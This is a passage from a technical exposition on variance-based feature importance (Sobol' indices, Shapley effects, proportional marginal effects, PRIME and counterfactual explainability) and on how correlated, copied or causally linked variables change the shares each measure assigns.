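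The first-order index does not satisfy the premise about needed variables, because it is 0 for W₁ even when flipping W₁ would always flip the decoder's output. Some researchers regard a zero of this kind as correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular attribution methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no association with the target but improve a prediction by correcting another variable. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) likewise requires a non-zero score exactly when a feature and the response are statistically associated.

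Suppose a thermometer's reading is W₃ = W₁ + W₂, where W₂ is the true temperature and W₁ is the instrument's error, which is independent of the temperature and has the same variance. The output to explain is the temperature. The error alone explains none of its variance and the reading alone explains half, but together they give the temperature exactly, because W₂ = W₃ − W₁. The error's total index is therefore 1/2 when the reading is the other explanatory variable. Someone who wants to know what drives the temperature would call this value absurd, because the instrument's error has no effect on the temperature, but an engineer deciding whether to calibrate the instrument would find it useful.

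For that first person, a rule that gives no credit to unassociated variables works well here. It works badly for the decoder, or for the staircase lamp with two switches, where the unassociated variable does control the output. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that scoring one feature at a time avoids crediting irrelevant features, but calls such scores insufficient because they also miss features that act only in combination.

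We can hardly give up the premise about unused variables. Suppose a measure keeps consistency and uses only the distribution. W₁'s share in every analysis must then equal its share when it is the only included variable, and that share can depend only on the joint distribution of W₁ and Y. In the three-coin example, W₁ and Y are two independent fair coins. If the measure gives W₁ a share of 0.3, it must also give 0.3 to every other fair coin that is independent of Y, including one that a stranger tosses in another country.

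The remaining option is to let a measure use more than the distribution. Counterfactual explainability, Gao and Zhao's own proposal, also requires a causal graph. Harel and colleagues reach a similar view from the gum example, seeing no way to resolve such cases without further information about the world.

### Two readings of the example

Gao and Zhao offer two ways to understand the jump from 0 to 1, and each goes with a different premise to abandon.

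One reading is that importance is relative to context. The total index then measures how much prediction would suffer if W₁ were dropped while the other included variables stayed. Prediction would not suffer at all for someone who has W₂, but it would fail completely for someone who has W₃. These results don't contradict each other, just as the two answers about the key in the one-time pad don't. On this reading, it is unfair to demand consistency, and Gao and Zhao concede that there is nothing inherently wrong with that. In practice, though, a statement such as "W₁ explains none of the variance" is incomplete unless it names the other variables in the analysis.

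The other reading is that the formulas Y = W₂ and Y = W₁W₃ stand for different causal models. Both equations are true of the data, but at most one describes how a given machine produces Y. Turning W₁ over in the encoder after the toss changes the slip of paper but not the output. Doing the same in the decoder flips the output. The share of 0 therefore belongs to the encoder and the share of 1 to the decoder, and the apparent conflict arises from treating two mechanisms as one.

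Under this second reading, the encoder's total index of 1 in {W₁, W₃} is an artefact. W₃ is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Once W₃ is known, W₁ and W₂ become informative about each other although neither affects the other, just as earache becomes informative about smoking among people who chew gum. *cc-Shapley* attributes the importance of suppressors to this effect and treats suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon.

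The first version of Gao and Zhao's paper, from 2024, gives a simpler form of this example with only two inputs. In the notation used here, the inputs W₁ and W₃ are independent fair coins, and the model is always Y = W₁W₃. If W₃ arises on its own, W₁'s counterfactual explainability is 1. If W₃ is the product of W₁ and a separate coin, W₁'s explainability is 0, because any change in W₁ also changes W₃ and the two changes cancel out in Y. Gao and Zhao concluded that statistical independence is not enough for functional ANOVA to explain a real system, and that the inputs must also have no causal effect on one another. The encoder's W₁ and W₃ would pass any statistical test of independence, even though the encoder computes one from the other.

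## Correlated and copied variables

Both rival analyses of the three coins used a pair of independent variables, but the variables in most recorded data are correlated. People with higher incomes tend to pay higher rents, for example, and hot days tend to be sunny. With correlated variables, adding a column that resembles an existing one can change the shares, even without any interaction.

### Why functional ANOVA needs independence

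The variances of the functional ANOVA pieces add up to the output's total variance because no two pieces are correlated. The argument for this relied on averaging over one variable with the others held fixed, which works only if that variable is independent of the others.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, illustrate the problem with Y = X₁ + X₂. The two variables are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Given X₁, the best prediction of X₂ is ρX₁, so E[Y | X₁] = (1 + ρ)X₁. The usual recipe then produces

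Y = (1 + ρ)X₁ + (1 + ρ)X₂ − ρ(X₁ + X₂).

The last piece is in the position of the interaction term, although Y is a plain sum with no interaction. The variances of the pieces also no longer sum to the variance of Y. With ρ = 0.5, Y has variance 3, but the pieces have variances 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 5.25.

One could instead split Y into X₁ and X₂, with no third piece. Each also averages to zero over its own variable, but their variances sum to 2. Both methods give the same pieces when the variables are independent, so the analyst has to choose between them only when the variables are correlated.

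Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, review attempts to extend the decomposition to dependent variables and find that none provides a single definition as the original does. Some later versions decompose the variance by projecting the output onto specially constructed components. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, objects that such components can be hard to relate to the observed variables.

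Explained variance is still well defined when variables are correlated. E[Y | variables in S] exists for any joint distribution in which Y has finite variance, and the law of total variance still holds. Analysts can therefore compute first-order indices, total indices and Shapley effects, but they can't interpret them as sums of separate pieces of variance. The total index still has a clear meaning. Hart and Gremaud prove that, with or without independence, a variable's total index is the smallest mean squared error, as a fraction of Var(Y), that can be achieved by approximating Y without that variable.

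### An unused variable with a used twin

Iooss and Prieur work through the simplest case, in which the output is Y = X₁. The model doesn't use X₂, but X₂ has correlation ρ with X₁. Both variables are again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, a lender's score might be just the applicant's income on a standard scale, while the file also records the applicant's rent.

Income alone explains everything, so v({X₁}) = 1, and adding rent can't improve on that. From rent alone, the best prediction of the score is ρX₂, which has variance ρ². Everything else follows from these values:

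- X₁ has a total index of 1 − ρ², because rent still predicts part of the score after income is gone. X₂ has a total index of 1 − 1 = 0.
- X₁ gains 1 if it enters first and 1 − ρ² if it enters second, so its Shapley effect is 1 − ρ²/2. X₂ gains ρ² or 0, so its Shapley effect is ρ²/2.

With a correlation of 0.9, ρ² is 0.81:

| | X₁ on its own | X₁ with X₂ included | X₂ with X₁ included |
|---|---|---|---|
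| First-order index | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Recording the rent lowers income's Shapley effect from 1 to 0.595 and its total index from 1 to 0.19, even though the lender still computes the score the same way.

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, draw the effect of correlation in linear regression as two overlapping circles. The overlap is the variance that either variable could explain. For income and rent, the overlap is 0.81. Only income can explain the other 0.19, and there is no variance that only rent can explain. The first-order indices count the overlap twice, the total indices leave it out, and the Shapley effects split it equally between the two variables.

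This reverses the pattern for independent variables: the first-order indices now sum to more than 1 (1.81) and the total indices to less than 1 (0.19). In this example, the Shapley effect still lies between the first-order and total indices, but Iooss and Prieur show that it need not. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where all three variables have variance 1, X₁ and X₃ have correlation ρ, and X₂ is independent of both. If ρ² = 0.5, the first-order and total indices of X₃ are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is about 0.29.

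The Shapley effect of X₃ combines credit for its interaction with X₂ and credit for its resemblance to X₁. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the measure's limitations. For example, suppose A and B are fair coins with values 1 and −1. Each has a Shapley effect of 1/2 when Y = AB and the coins are independent, and also when Y = A and B is an exact copy of A, even though predicting Y requires both coins in the first case and either one is enough in the second. The total indices distinguish the two cases, since both are 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

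### Exact copies

If the included set contains m identical variables, any one of which determines Y, only the first to enter raises the explained variance. Each variable is first in 1/m of the orders, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/m. The total indices are all 0 when m is at least 2. Cho and Joseph use a case like this to show that Shapley effects shrink towards zero as redundant variables are added.

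Iooss and Prieur recall a result that two variables have the same Shapley effect if each can be computed exactly from the other, even if their values differ. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit therefore get equal shares of the output variance, whichever one the model uses.

Total indices can be misleading well before variables become exact copies. Hart and Gremaud analyse a weighted sum of five correlated normal variables, in which X₁ and X₂ have the largest weights, 20 and 16. At the strongest correlation they consider, the total indices of X₁ and X₂ are only 0.0087 and 0.0196, but removing both variables loses 0.4228 of the variance. This is because when only one is removed, the other makes up for its absence. An analyst who judged both dispensable from their separate indices would therefore be wrong. If the variables were independent, the joint index could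 not exceed the sum of the separate ones.

A small total index also no longer means that a variable can safely be fixed at a constant. In the lender's case, income has a total index of 0.19. If the analyst fixes income at its mean and leaves the score's formula alone, the score becomes a constant, and the average squared error is 100 percent of the variance. To reduce the error to 19 percent, the analyst has to replace income with its best prediction from rent, 0.9·X₂. Hart and Gremaud recommend this kind of replacement for correlated variables. The total index measures the error left after predicting the output as well as possible from the remaining variables, not the error from fixing the variable at a constant.

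### What an auditor sees

Suppose an auditor judges how strongly a score depends on age by looking only at age's share. Let the score be 2X + Z, where X is age and Z is income, independent of each other and both with variance 1. Age has a Shapley effect of 0.8 and income has one of 0.2. If the file instead has five columns that each encode age exactly, such as year of birth and years until retirement at 65, each of them has a Shapley effect of 0.16 and a total index of 0. Income then ranks first by Shapley effect, although no applicant's score has changed. Income's share stays at 0.2, consistent with Iooss and Prieur's result that when an independent variable enters the output through a separate term, its three indices are equal, whatever the correlations among the other variables.

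A variable can also get a large share when the formula does not use it. If a score uses only income, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with age, age gets a Shapley effect of 0.18. An auditor who asks whether older applicants tend to get different scores may want that figure, but it would mislead one who asks whether the formula uses age. The total index for age is 0, which correctly reflects that the formula does not use it. However, the index would also be 0 if the formula did use age and the file contained a copy of that variable. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the size of a share alone whether the formula uses age.

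The better check is to remove all the age columns together. In the first example, this loses 0.8 of the variance, however many copies there are. But the auditor has to know which columns belong together. Hart and Gremaud suggest using the correlations to choose the groups. Each joint index needs one more batch of model runs.

Routine data preparation also creates copies. Analysts often use one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical variable into several columns of zeros and ones. A smoking variable becomes one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", each of which determines the other. Hwang and colleagues warn that an explanation can then assign high importance to both for the same reason. If race has four categories and four columns, any three columns determine the fourth, so each column has a total index of 0 even if the model uses only race. Treating the four columns as one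 variable fixes this. Hwang and colleagues similarly add up the SHAP values for all the columns that came from one variable.

### How recoding moved SHAP values in retrained models

In the test described earlier, Hwang and colleagues grouped ages into bands without changing the classifier. In other experiments, they recoded a variable and trained a new model each time. The main dataset had eight features for each of 46,144 people in Virginia, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

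Age became more important as the number of bands grew, which makes sense because finer bands preserve more information. For individual people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

The results for race were less even. The researchers kept one group separate and merged all the others, which lowered race's average SHAP value whichever group they kept. Separating only White people barely lowered the average, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. Separating only Asian people reduced both figures substantially, but among the few people for whom race still came first, its average SHAP value was higher than under the original coding. An auditor who looked only at averages across everyone would have missed both the drop in the number of people for whom race came first and the higher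 value among those who remained.

Hwang and colleagues then tested how a company could hide a variable's importance. They used an optimisation program to search for age bands that would lower age in the ranking, while requiring the explanations to match the model's predictions at least as often as they did with bands of equal width. In the income data, the explanations still matched 88.6 percent of predictions with two bands and 94.7 percent with six. Race didn't require a search. In a second dataset, on the public health insurance of 25,524 people, merging White and Black people into one category brought race's importance close to zero, and 98 percent of the explanations still matched.

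The experiments show that decisions most analysts would consider routine can change an attribution enough to alter an auditor's conclusion. However, the attributions are SHAP values for single predictions, not shares of variance, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of correlation.

### Repairs that use only the joint distribution

Several measures aim to handle dependent variables without causal information. The lender's score is a convenient test for them because Y = X₁, and X₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the other explanatory variable.

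Covariance-based indices keep the recipe for the pieces but replace each piece's variance with its covariance with Y:

S_S = Cov(f_S, Y) / Var(Y).

Hart and Gremaud trace these indices to a 2010 paper by Li, Rabitz and colleagues. The pieces add up to Y, so their covariances with Y add up to Var(Y), and the indices sum to 1 however the variables depend on each other. For the lender's score, the pieces are X₁, ρX₂ and −ρX₂. The indices are 1 for income, 0.81 for rent and −0.81 for the pair.

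One can read −0.81 as a correction for counting the overlap twice. But it appears as the interaction term for a score that has no interaction, and if the score did have one, the same number would combine the interaction with the correction. Hart and Gremaud conclude that such indices can't serve as contributions to the variance. Iooss and Prieur note that indices based on one of the generalised decompositions can also be negative.

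Another approach removes the correlation first. The analyst orders the variables and replaces each one with the part that the earlier ones can't predict. The new variables are independent, so functional ANOVA applies again. If income comes first, it accounts for all of the score's variance and the leftover part of rent accounts for none. If rent comes first, it accounts for 0.81 of the variance and the leftover part of income for 0.19.

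The answer depends on the order, and d variables can be ordered in d! ways. Iooss and Prieur describe a proposal to report indices for each variable both when it comes first and when it comes last. The indices for income then range from 0.19 to 1, and those for rent from 0 to 0.81. This shows the ambiguity, but it gives the analyst four numbers for every variable, and Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it difficult to carry out.

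An analyst could also treat income and rent as a single variable, which avoids dividing the overlap but gives no separate figure for either. Redrawing the inputs independently would remove the correlation, but the results would then describe a different population of applicants.

### Proportional marginal effects

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule meant to stop unused variables from getting credit. Shapley effects can give such variables credit, a problem known in the field as "Shapley's joke". With two variables, both rules start by giving each variable its total index, which is 0.19 for income and 0 for rent. The two variables together explain 1, so 0.81 is left to divide. Shapley's rule splits this equally, for totals of 0.595 for income and 0.405 for rent. The proportional rule splits it in the ratio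 of the total indices, 0.19 to 0, so income ends up with 1 and rent with 0.

For more variables, let w(S) = v(all) − v(all but S) be the joint total index of the set S. The variables enter one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in w when it joins. The shares are averages over all the orders, as with Shapley effects, but the orders have unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to

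1 / [w(first variable) × w(first two) × … × w(all)].

The rule therefore gives more weight to orders that begin with variables of little value. If some of these values are zero, the rule replaces them with the same small positive number and takes the limit as that number approaches zero.

Herin and colleagues prove that, if no variable is an exact function of the others, the proportional rule gives a share of exactly 0 to any variable the output can be computed without and a positive share to every other variable. The rule also divides credit among the variables the output does use differently from the Shapley effects. If Y = X₁ + 0.5·X₂, the proportional shares are 0.8 and 0.2, in the ratio of the squared coefficients, at any correlation short of perfect. The Shapley effects at a correlation of 0.9 are about 0.53 and 0.47.

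Perfect correlation is an awkward exception. For the lender's score, the rule gives income 1 and rent 0 even at a correlation of 0.9999. If rent were an exact copy of income, both total indices would be 0, so the rule would give each variable 1/2. An analyst with real data could hardly distinguish these two situations, because income's total index is only 0.0002 at a correlation of 0.9999.

Estimation is also difficult because, in a finite sample, the estimated total index of an unused variable is rarely exactly 0. In October 2026, Cho and Joseph proposed proportional inclusive marginal effects, or PRIME, to deal with this. A search first adds variables that increase the explained variance by more than the sampling noise, then removes any that can be dropped without reducing it by more than the noise. The proportional rule divides the credit among the variables that remain, and the rest get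 0. The shares are fractions of the variance that the retained variables explain, so random noise in the output doesn't count.

Cho and Joseph tested PRIME on a standard function of five inputs, each paired with a correlated variable that the function does not use. With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9 in the underlying normal variables, PRIME assigned zero importance to the unused variables in most of the 30 repetitions. Averages of absolute SHAP values gave all of them some importance. A version of Shapley effects that also selects variables first often wrongly identified two of them as important.

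The average relative error in the shares was 0.103 for PRIME and 0.748 for an existing estimator of proportional marginal effects, which sometimes produced negative shares. PRIME's better way of estimating explained variance, which fits a small linear regression around each observation, seems to have contributed more to this improvement than selecting variables did. When Cho and Joseph kept all ten variables and changed nothing else, the error was still only 0.134.

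Variable selection doesn't solve the problem of exact copies. If the search keeps one of two identical columns, that column gets all the credit, though there is no basis in the data for choosing it over the other. Gao and Zhao argue that the choice should depend on where the copy came from, as with an unauthorised copy of an online video.

### The share that still changes

Proportional marginal effects do keep one share steady in the lender's case. Income gets 1 with or without rent in the analysis. The instability now falls on rent:

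| | X₂ on its own | X₂ with X₁ included |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.81 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.81 | 0 |
| PRIME | 1 | 0 |

PRIME starts at 1 because rent on its own accounts for all the variance that the included variables explain.

No adjustment to the formula can prevent this drop while still giving unused variables zero, for the same reason as with the encoder and the decoder. A lender who computed the score from rent plus some random noise would produce the same records of rents and scores, so a measure that uses only the joint distribution of rent and score must give rent the same share whether or not the lender uses it. If that share is the 0.81 that rent explains, a measure that gives unused variables zero must lower it to 0 when income is added. The first-order index avoids the drop only by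 giving 0.81 to a variable the lender doesn't use.

The same problem affects variables that the output does use. For Y = X₁ + 0.5·X₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between X₁ and X₂, X₂ explains about 0.91 of the variance on its own, but its proportional marginal effect is 0.2 once X₁ is included. X₁ goes from about 0.98 to 0.8 when X₂ is included. Each variable, when analysed alone, gets credit for much of what the other contributes, and we can't tell how much from the records of that variable and the output alone.

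## Counterfactual explainability, a variance measure built on a causal graph

We can't tell from the records alone whether the lender uses rent, so Gao and Zhao add information from a causal graph. Their measure, counterfactual explainability, is much like the total index in that it is the average squared change in the output after a random redraw. But only the part of a variable that its causes don't account for is redrawn.

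### A graph with two arrows

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The thermostat example has the graph X → M → Y, where X is the thermostat setting, M is the room temperature and Y is the reading on a perfect thermometer. No arrow runs from X to Y, because the setting affects the reading only through the room temperature. X is a root, a variable with no causes in the graph.

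Each variable has a structural equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a random term of its own. With temperatures counted from their usual level, the equations are:

- X = E_X
- M = X + E_M
- Y = M

E_M is the effect of the weather. The random terms are the variables' intrinsic noise, which is the randomness that does not come from their causes. A root has no causes, so all of its randomness is intrinsic. The thermometer is perfect, so Y has no intrinsic noise.

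An equation is structural if it still holds after someone intervenes. Turning the thermostat up by two degrees makes the room two degrees warmer, as M = X + E_M predicts. The equation M = Y fits the data just as well, but it isn't structural, because holding a match under the thermometer raises the reading without heating the room.

Structural equations also describe what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. On a day when the weather adds one degree, M would be 1 at a setting of 0 and 3 at a setting of 2. These are potential outcomes of M, and only one of them happens. Gao and Zhao define their measure by the complete list of a variable's potential outcomes, one for each combination of values of its direct causes, because different equations can give the same list. For example, writing M = X + 2F, where F is half of E_M, changes the noise term but does not change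 the value of M at any setting. In the examples below, redrawing the list is equivalent to redrawing the noise.

Substituting each equation into the next gives Y = E_X + E_M. The same substitution turns the output of any causal graph into a function of noise terms alone, which are independent by assumption. Functional ANOVA requires independent inputs, and the variables in the graph are rarely independent. For example, if E_X and E_M have the same variance, the setting and the room temperature have a correlation of 0.71, even though the noise terms are uncorrelated.

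### The twin with different genes

The idea for the measure came from heritability, the question of how much of the variation in a trait such as height is due to genes. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, answer it with a thought experiment. Take a person with genes G who grew up in environment E. Now imagine a twin who has a fresh random draw of genes, G′, but lives through exactly the same environment. If such twins always turned out alike, genes would explain nothing. The share due to genes is

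ξ(G) = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y)),

where Y is the person's trait and Y′ is the twin's. The 2 is there for the same reason as the halving in pick-freeze. The share also equals 1 minus the correlation between Y and Y′.

Real fraternal twins don't quite fit the description, because both get their genes from the same two parents. Lei and colleagues therefore distinguish between a twin whose genes come from the whole population and one whose genes come from the same parents. Ordinary twin studies often estimate heritability with Falconer's formula, which doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.8 and 0.5, the formula would give a heritability of 0.6. The share from the thought experiment with the second kind of twin would be half of that, 0.3, provided that genes and environment do not interact.

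When they do interact, the share includes the interaction. Suppose half of a plant population carries a gene that adds one centimetre to a plant's height in a wet year and subtracts one in a dry year, wet and dry years are equally common, and nothing else affects height. Carriers and non-carriers then have the same average height, so the gene's first-order index is 0. Lei and colleagues define "broad-sense heritability" by the same formula, so it is also 0. But a plant and its twin differ by one centimetre when exactly one of them carries the gene, which happens half the time, so the average squared difference is 1/2. The variance of height is also 1/2. The gene's share is half the average squared difference divided by the variance, which is 1/2.

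### Redrawing the noise

Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, explains how to extend the twin from genes to any variable on a causal graph. The variable's intrinsic noise takes the place of the genes, and all the other noise takes the place of the environment. To find the share of variable k:

1. Draw all the noise terms and compute every variable, causes before effects.
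2. Redraw only the noise of variable k, keep all the other noise terms, and compute every variable again.
3. Halve the average squared change in the output and divide it by Var(Y).

Let E_X and E_M both have variance 1, so that the thermometer reading has variance 2. Redrawing the setting changes the reading by E_X′ − E_X, which has an average square of 2. Half of that is 1, and dividing by the reading's variance gives the setting a share of 1/2. The same calculation for the weather gives the room temperature the other 1/2.

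The second step keeps the other noise terms fixed but lets the other variables respond. When M is in the analysis, the total index instead holds the room temperature fixed while changing the setting, so the reading doesn't change and the setting gets 0.

Redrawing only the noise, not the whole variable, also matters because otherwise a variable's share can exceed 100 percent. Suppose W₂ = W₁ + E₂, where both terms have variance 1, and Y = W₂ − W₁, which is just E₂. Replacing W₂ with an independent draw from its own distribution changes Y by W₂′ − W₂, which has an average square of 4. Half of that is 2, but Y has variance 1, so W₂ would explain 200 percent of it. Redrawing E₂ gives 100 percent. Lei and colleagues find that a version of heritability can also exceed 100 percent. It compares a person with an "adopted" counterpart, who has the genes of an unrelated family's child but grows up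 with the person's own parents.

Zhang and Gao prove that, when the variables are independent, a variable's share is 0 if and only if it has no effect on any unit. Statisticians call this hypothesis Fisher's sharp null. It is much stronger than an average effect of 0, since a drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of 0 but still affects every patient.

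### Copies and correlated variables

In Gao and Zhao's example of a copied variable, one YouTube channel makes a video, W₁, another uploads a copy, W₂, without permission, and a model predicts the revenue, Y. The two columns are identical in the data, so each would get half of the Shapley credit and a total index of 0. On the causal graph, an arrow runs from W₁ to W₂, and the equation W₂ = W₁ has no noise term. Because the copy has no noise of its own to redraw, its share is 0, and the original gets all the credit.

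The same reasoning applies to the five columns that encoded age. If year of birth is the root and the lender's software calculates the other four columns from it, year of birth gets the full 0.8 and the calculated columns get 0, however many there are.

However, the copy gets 0 even if it is the only variable in the model's formula. A doctor's risk score might depend only on body mass index, but height and weight determine that index exactly, so it has no noise of its own and gets 0. Every hidden unit in an ordinary neural network would get 0 for the same reason. Counterfactual explainability attributes variation to the variables where it enters the system, so an auditor who wants to know which columns a formula uses needs a different measure.

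An intermediate variable's share also depends on how noisy it is. Gao and Zhao built a small network in which a first layer of three random inputs feeds a second layer of two nodes, each of which adds its own noise. The second layer was more important at first. When they cut its noise to a sixth of the original size and changed nothing else, the first layer became more important.

For variables that are correlated but not identical, the result depends on the direction of the arrow between them. In the lender's case, the score is income, which has a correlation of 0.9 with rent. If income affects rent, redrawing the noise in rent does not change the score, so income gets 1 and rent gets 0. If rent affected income, perhaps because the applicants were landlords and the file recorded the rent they collected, rent would get 0.81 and income 0.19. Removing the correlation in one order or the other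 gave the same two pairs of numbers. The analyst had no reason to prefer either order then, but a causal graph provides one.

### Shares as areas in a Venn diagram

Because the noise terms are independent, their shares behave like areas. Gao and Zhao call the collection of all the regions in the diagram the explanation algebra and write it with three logical signs: A ∨ B means "A or B", A ∧ B means "A and B together", and ¬A means "not A". For Y = 2A + B + AB with independent coins, A is a circle with an area of 5/6 and B is a circle with an area of 2/6. The overlap is 1/6, so

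ξ(A ∨ B) = ξ(A) + ξ(B) − ξ(A ∧ B) = 5/6 + 2/6 − 1/6 = 1.

The overlap is the interaction. An analyst can measure it directly by redrawing both coins and combining the outputs for all four pairs of old and new values:

ξ(A ∧ B) = Var[Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B) − Y(A, B′) + Y(A, B)] / (4 Var(Y)).

The main effects cancel inside the brackets, leaving (A′ − A)(B′ − B), which has variance 4. Dividing by 4 × 6 gives 1/6, as expected. According to Zhao, he and Gao had already written a conference paper using this formula when Owen told them it was superset importance, a quantity Giles Hooker introduced in 2004.

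The diagram shows the older indices. A variable's total index is the area of its circle, and its first-order index is the area of the part that no other circle covers. The Shapley effect divides each overlap equally among the circles that form it. The diagram also makes some facts obvious that otherwise take a proof. When the variables determine the output, their total indices sum to at least 1, because the circles cover the whole region, so their areas add up to at least the area of the region. If two variables don't interact, they can't both belong to a three-way interaction, because their circles don't overlap, so no point can lie in both circles and a third.

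Gao and Zhao draw the diagram for several functions of three independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum W₁ + W₂ + W₃ gives three separate circles, each with an area of 1/3. The product W₁W₂W₃ gives three circles of area 1 that coincide. For W₁W₂ + W₁W₃ + W₂W₃, each circle has an area of 2/3 and shares an area of 1/3 with each of the others, but no point lies in all three.

The overlap in this diagram is the variance that neither variable can explain without the other. In the two circles that Il Idrissi and colleagues drew for correlated variables, the overlap is instead the variance that either variable could explain alone.

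On a causal graph, each circle represents a noise term. If the output has its own noise, that noise also gets a circle, and the explanatory variables together can account for less than all of the output's variance.

### The axioms behind the total index

The halved average squared change might seem an arbitrary choice. Gao and Zhao justify it, for independent variables, with a set of axioms about how much of the output a set of variables accounts for. Apart from a symmetry condition, the axioms require roughly the following:

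- All the variables together account for an amount that depends only on the distribution of the output. The amount is never negative and has no sudden jumps.
- If the output is a sum of parts that come from different variables, the amounts for the parts add up.
- To find the amount for some of the variables, fix the others at particular values, see how much the remaining variables account for, and average over the values of the fixed ones.
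- Amounts for variables and their interactions combine like areas.

The first two requirements lead to the variance. Suppose an output is the sum of two independent parts with standard deviations of 3 and 4. Their variances, 9 and 16, add up to the output's variance of 25, but the output's standard deviation is 5, not 7. Means also add up, but they can be negative. A theorem that Lutz Mattner published in 1999 implies that only the variance and its constant multiples meet both requirements.

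The averaging rule then gives the total index. In the two-coin example, the output is 3A + 1 when B is fixed at +1, with variance 9, and A − 1 when B is fixed at −1, with variance 1. The average variance is 5, and dividing it by the output's total variance of 6 gives A's total index, 5/6. The first-order index would have 4 in place of 5, and the Shapley effect would have 4.5.

So the choice among the indices depends mostly on the averaging rule. This rule is based on A's effect once B is fixed, which gives A the whole interaction. Someone who prefers to split interactions equally could reasonably reject the averaging rule, and would then have no reason to accept the conclusion. The axioms also don't cover dependent variables. Applying them to noise terms is a further decision, supported by examples such as the copied video.

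### The three coins again

Suppose three coins, W₁, W₂ and W₃, each have the value 1 or −1, their product is always 1, and the output is W₂. The total index of W₁ depends on which other coins the analyst includes, while its counterfactual share depends on which coins a machine tosses and which it computes from the others.

The decoder tosses W₁ and W₃. Suppose it multiplies them to get W₂ and displays W₂ as Y. Redrawing W₁ flips the output half the time, so W₁'s share is 1. Leaving W₂ or W₃ out of the analysis doesn't change this share. Without W₃, the equation for W₂ becomes W₁ times a random sign, which is the unrecorded W₃. Without W₂, the output depends directly on W₁ and W₃. In both cases, redrawing W₁ still flips the output half the time.

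The encoder draws W₁ and W₂ at random and computes W₃ only as a by-product. Redrawing W₁ therefore doesn't change the output, so W₁'s share is 0.

| Included set | Total index of W₁ | Counterfactual share of W₁ if W₁ and W₃ are the roots | Counterfactual share of W₁ if W₁ and W₂ are the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W₁} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₂} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {W₁, W₃} | 1 | 1 | not allowed |
| {W₁, W₂, W₃} | 0 | 1 | 0 |

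The last column has a gap because W₂ is a common cause of W₃ and Y. If the analyst leaves W₂ out, the noise in W₃ and Y is the same coin flip. The analyst can't redraw it for one variable and keep it fixed for the other, so the definition doesn't apply. The set without W₂ is also the one in which W₁'s total index of 1 is misleading for the encoder.

Similarly, if income affects both rent and the score in the lender's case, an analysis of rent alone leaves out their common cause, so rent has no counterfactual share in that analysis.

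When the hidden cause links two explanatory variables, Gao and Zhao suggest treating them as one large factor, because their interaction generally can't be separated from the effect of the shared cause. The factor then gets a single share, with no separate shares for the variables in it. This doesn't help with {W₁, W₃}, where the hidden coin links W₃ to the output.

### One distribution, three graphs

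Gao and Zhao give the shares for three graphs that could connect A and B in a two-variable version of the example. In all three, the output is Y = AB, and A and B are independent fair coins.

| Causal relation | Equations | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A affects B | A = E_A, B = A·E_B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B affects A | B = E_B, A = B·E_A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither affects the other | A = E_A, B = E_B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

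The staircase lamp, which is on when its two switches match, illustrates the first row. If a motor flips the upstairs switch whenever someone flips the downstairs one, flipping the downstairs switch never changes the lamp, because flipping both switches doesn't change whether they match. Flipping the upstairs switch does change the lamp, because the motor doesn't flip the downstairs switch in response.

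A log of both switches and the lamp would look the same for all three wirings, so the total indices of A and B are 1 in every row. They match the counterfactual shares only when neither switch affects the other.

Two analysts who believe in different causal graphs will report different shares for the same data. Gao and Zhao consider this desirable because the analysts disagree about how the system works. A company could choose the graph that suits it, but a graph is a claim about the world that other people can try to refute, unlike a choice of included variables. In the lamp example, anyone can test the graph by flipping a switch.

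### Which shares stay the same

The three-coin table is an instance of a general theorem that Gao and Zhao call ancestral consistency. The theorem compares a causal graph with a smaller one that leaves out some of its variables. A set of variables is ancestral if it contains every direct or indirect cause of its members in the graph. In X → M → Y, {X} and {X, M} are ancestral, but {M} is not.

The theorem needs three conditions. The large graph must be a correct causal model with independent noise terms. No omitted variable may affect two of the remaining variables (counting the output as one) by separate routes. Finally, the smaller graph must keep every variable in some set S that is ancestral in the large graph. The shares of the variables in S, and of the interactions among them, are then the same in both graphs.

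A root is an ancestral set by itself, so its share stays the same when other variables are added or removed, as long as no omitted variable becomes a hidden common cause. This is why W₁'s share stays at 1 with the decoder and at 0 with the encoder.

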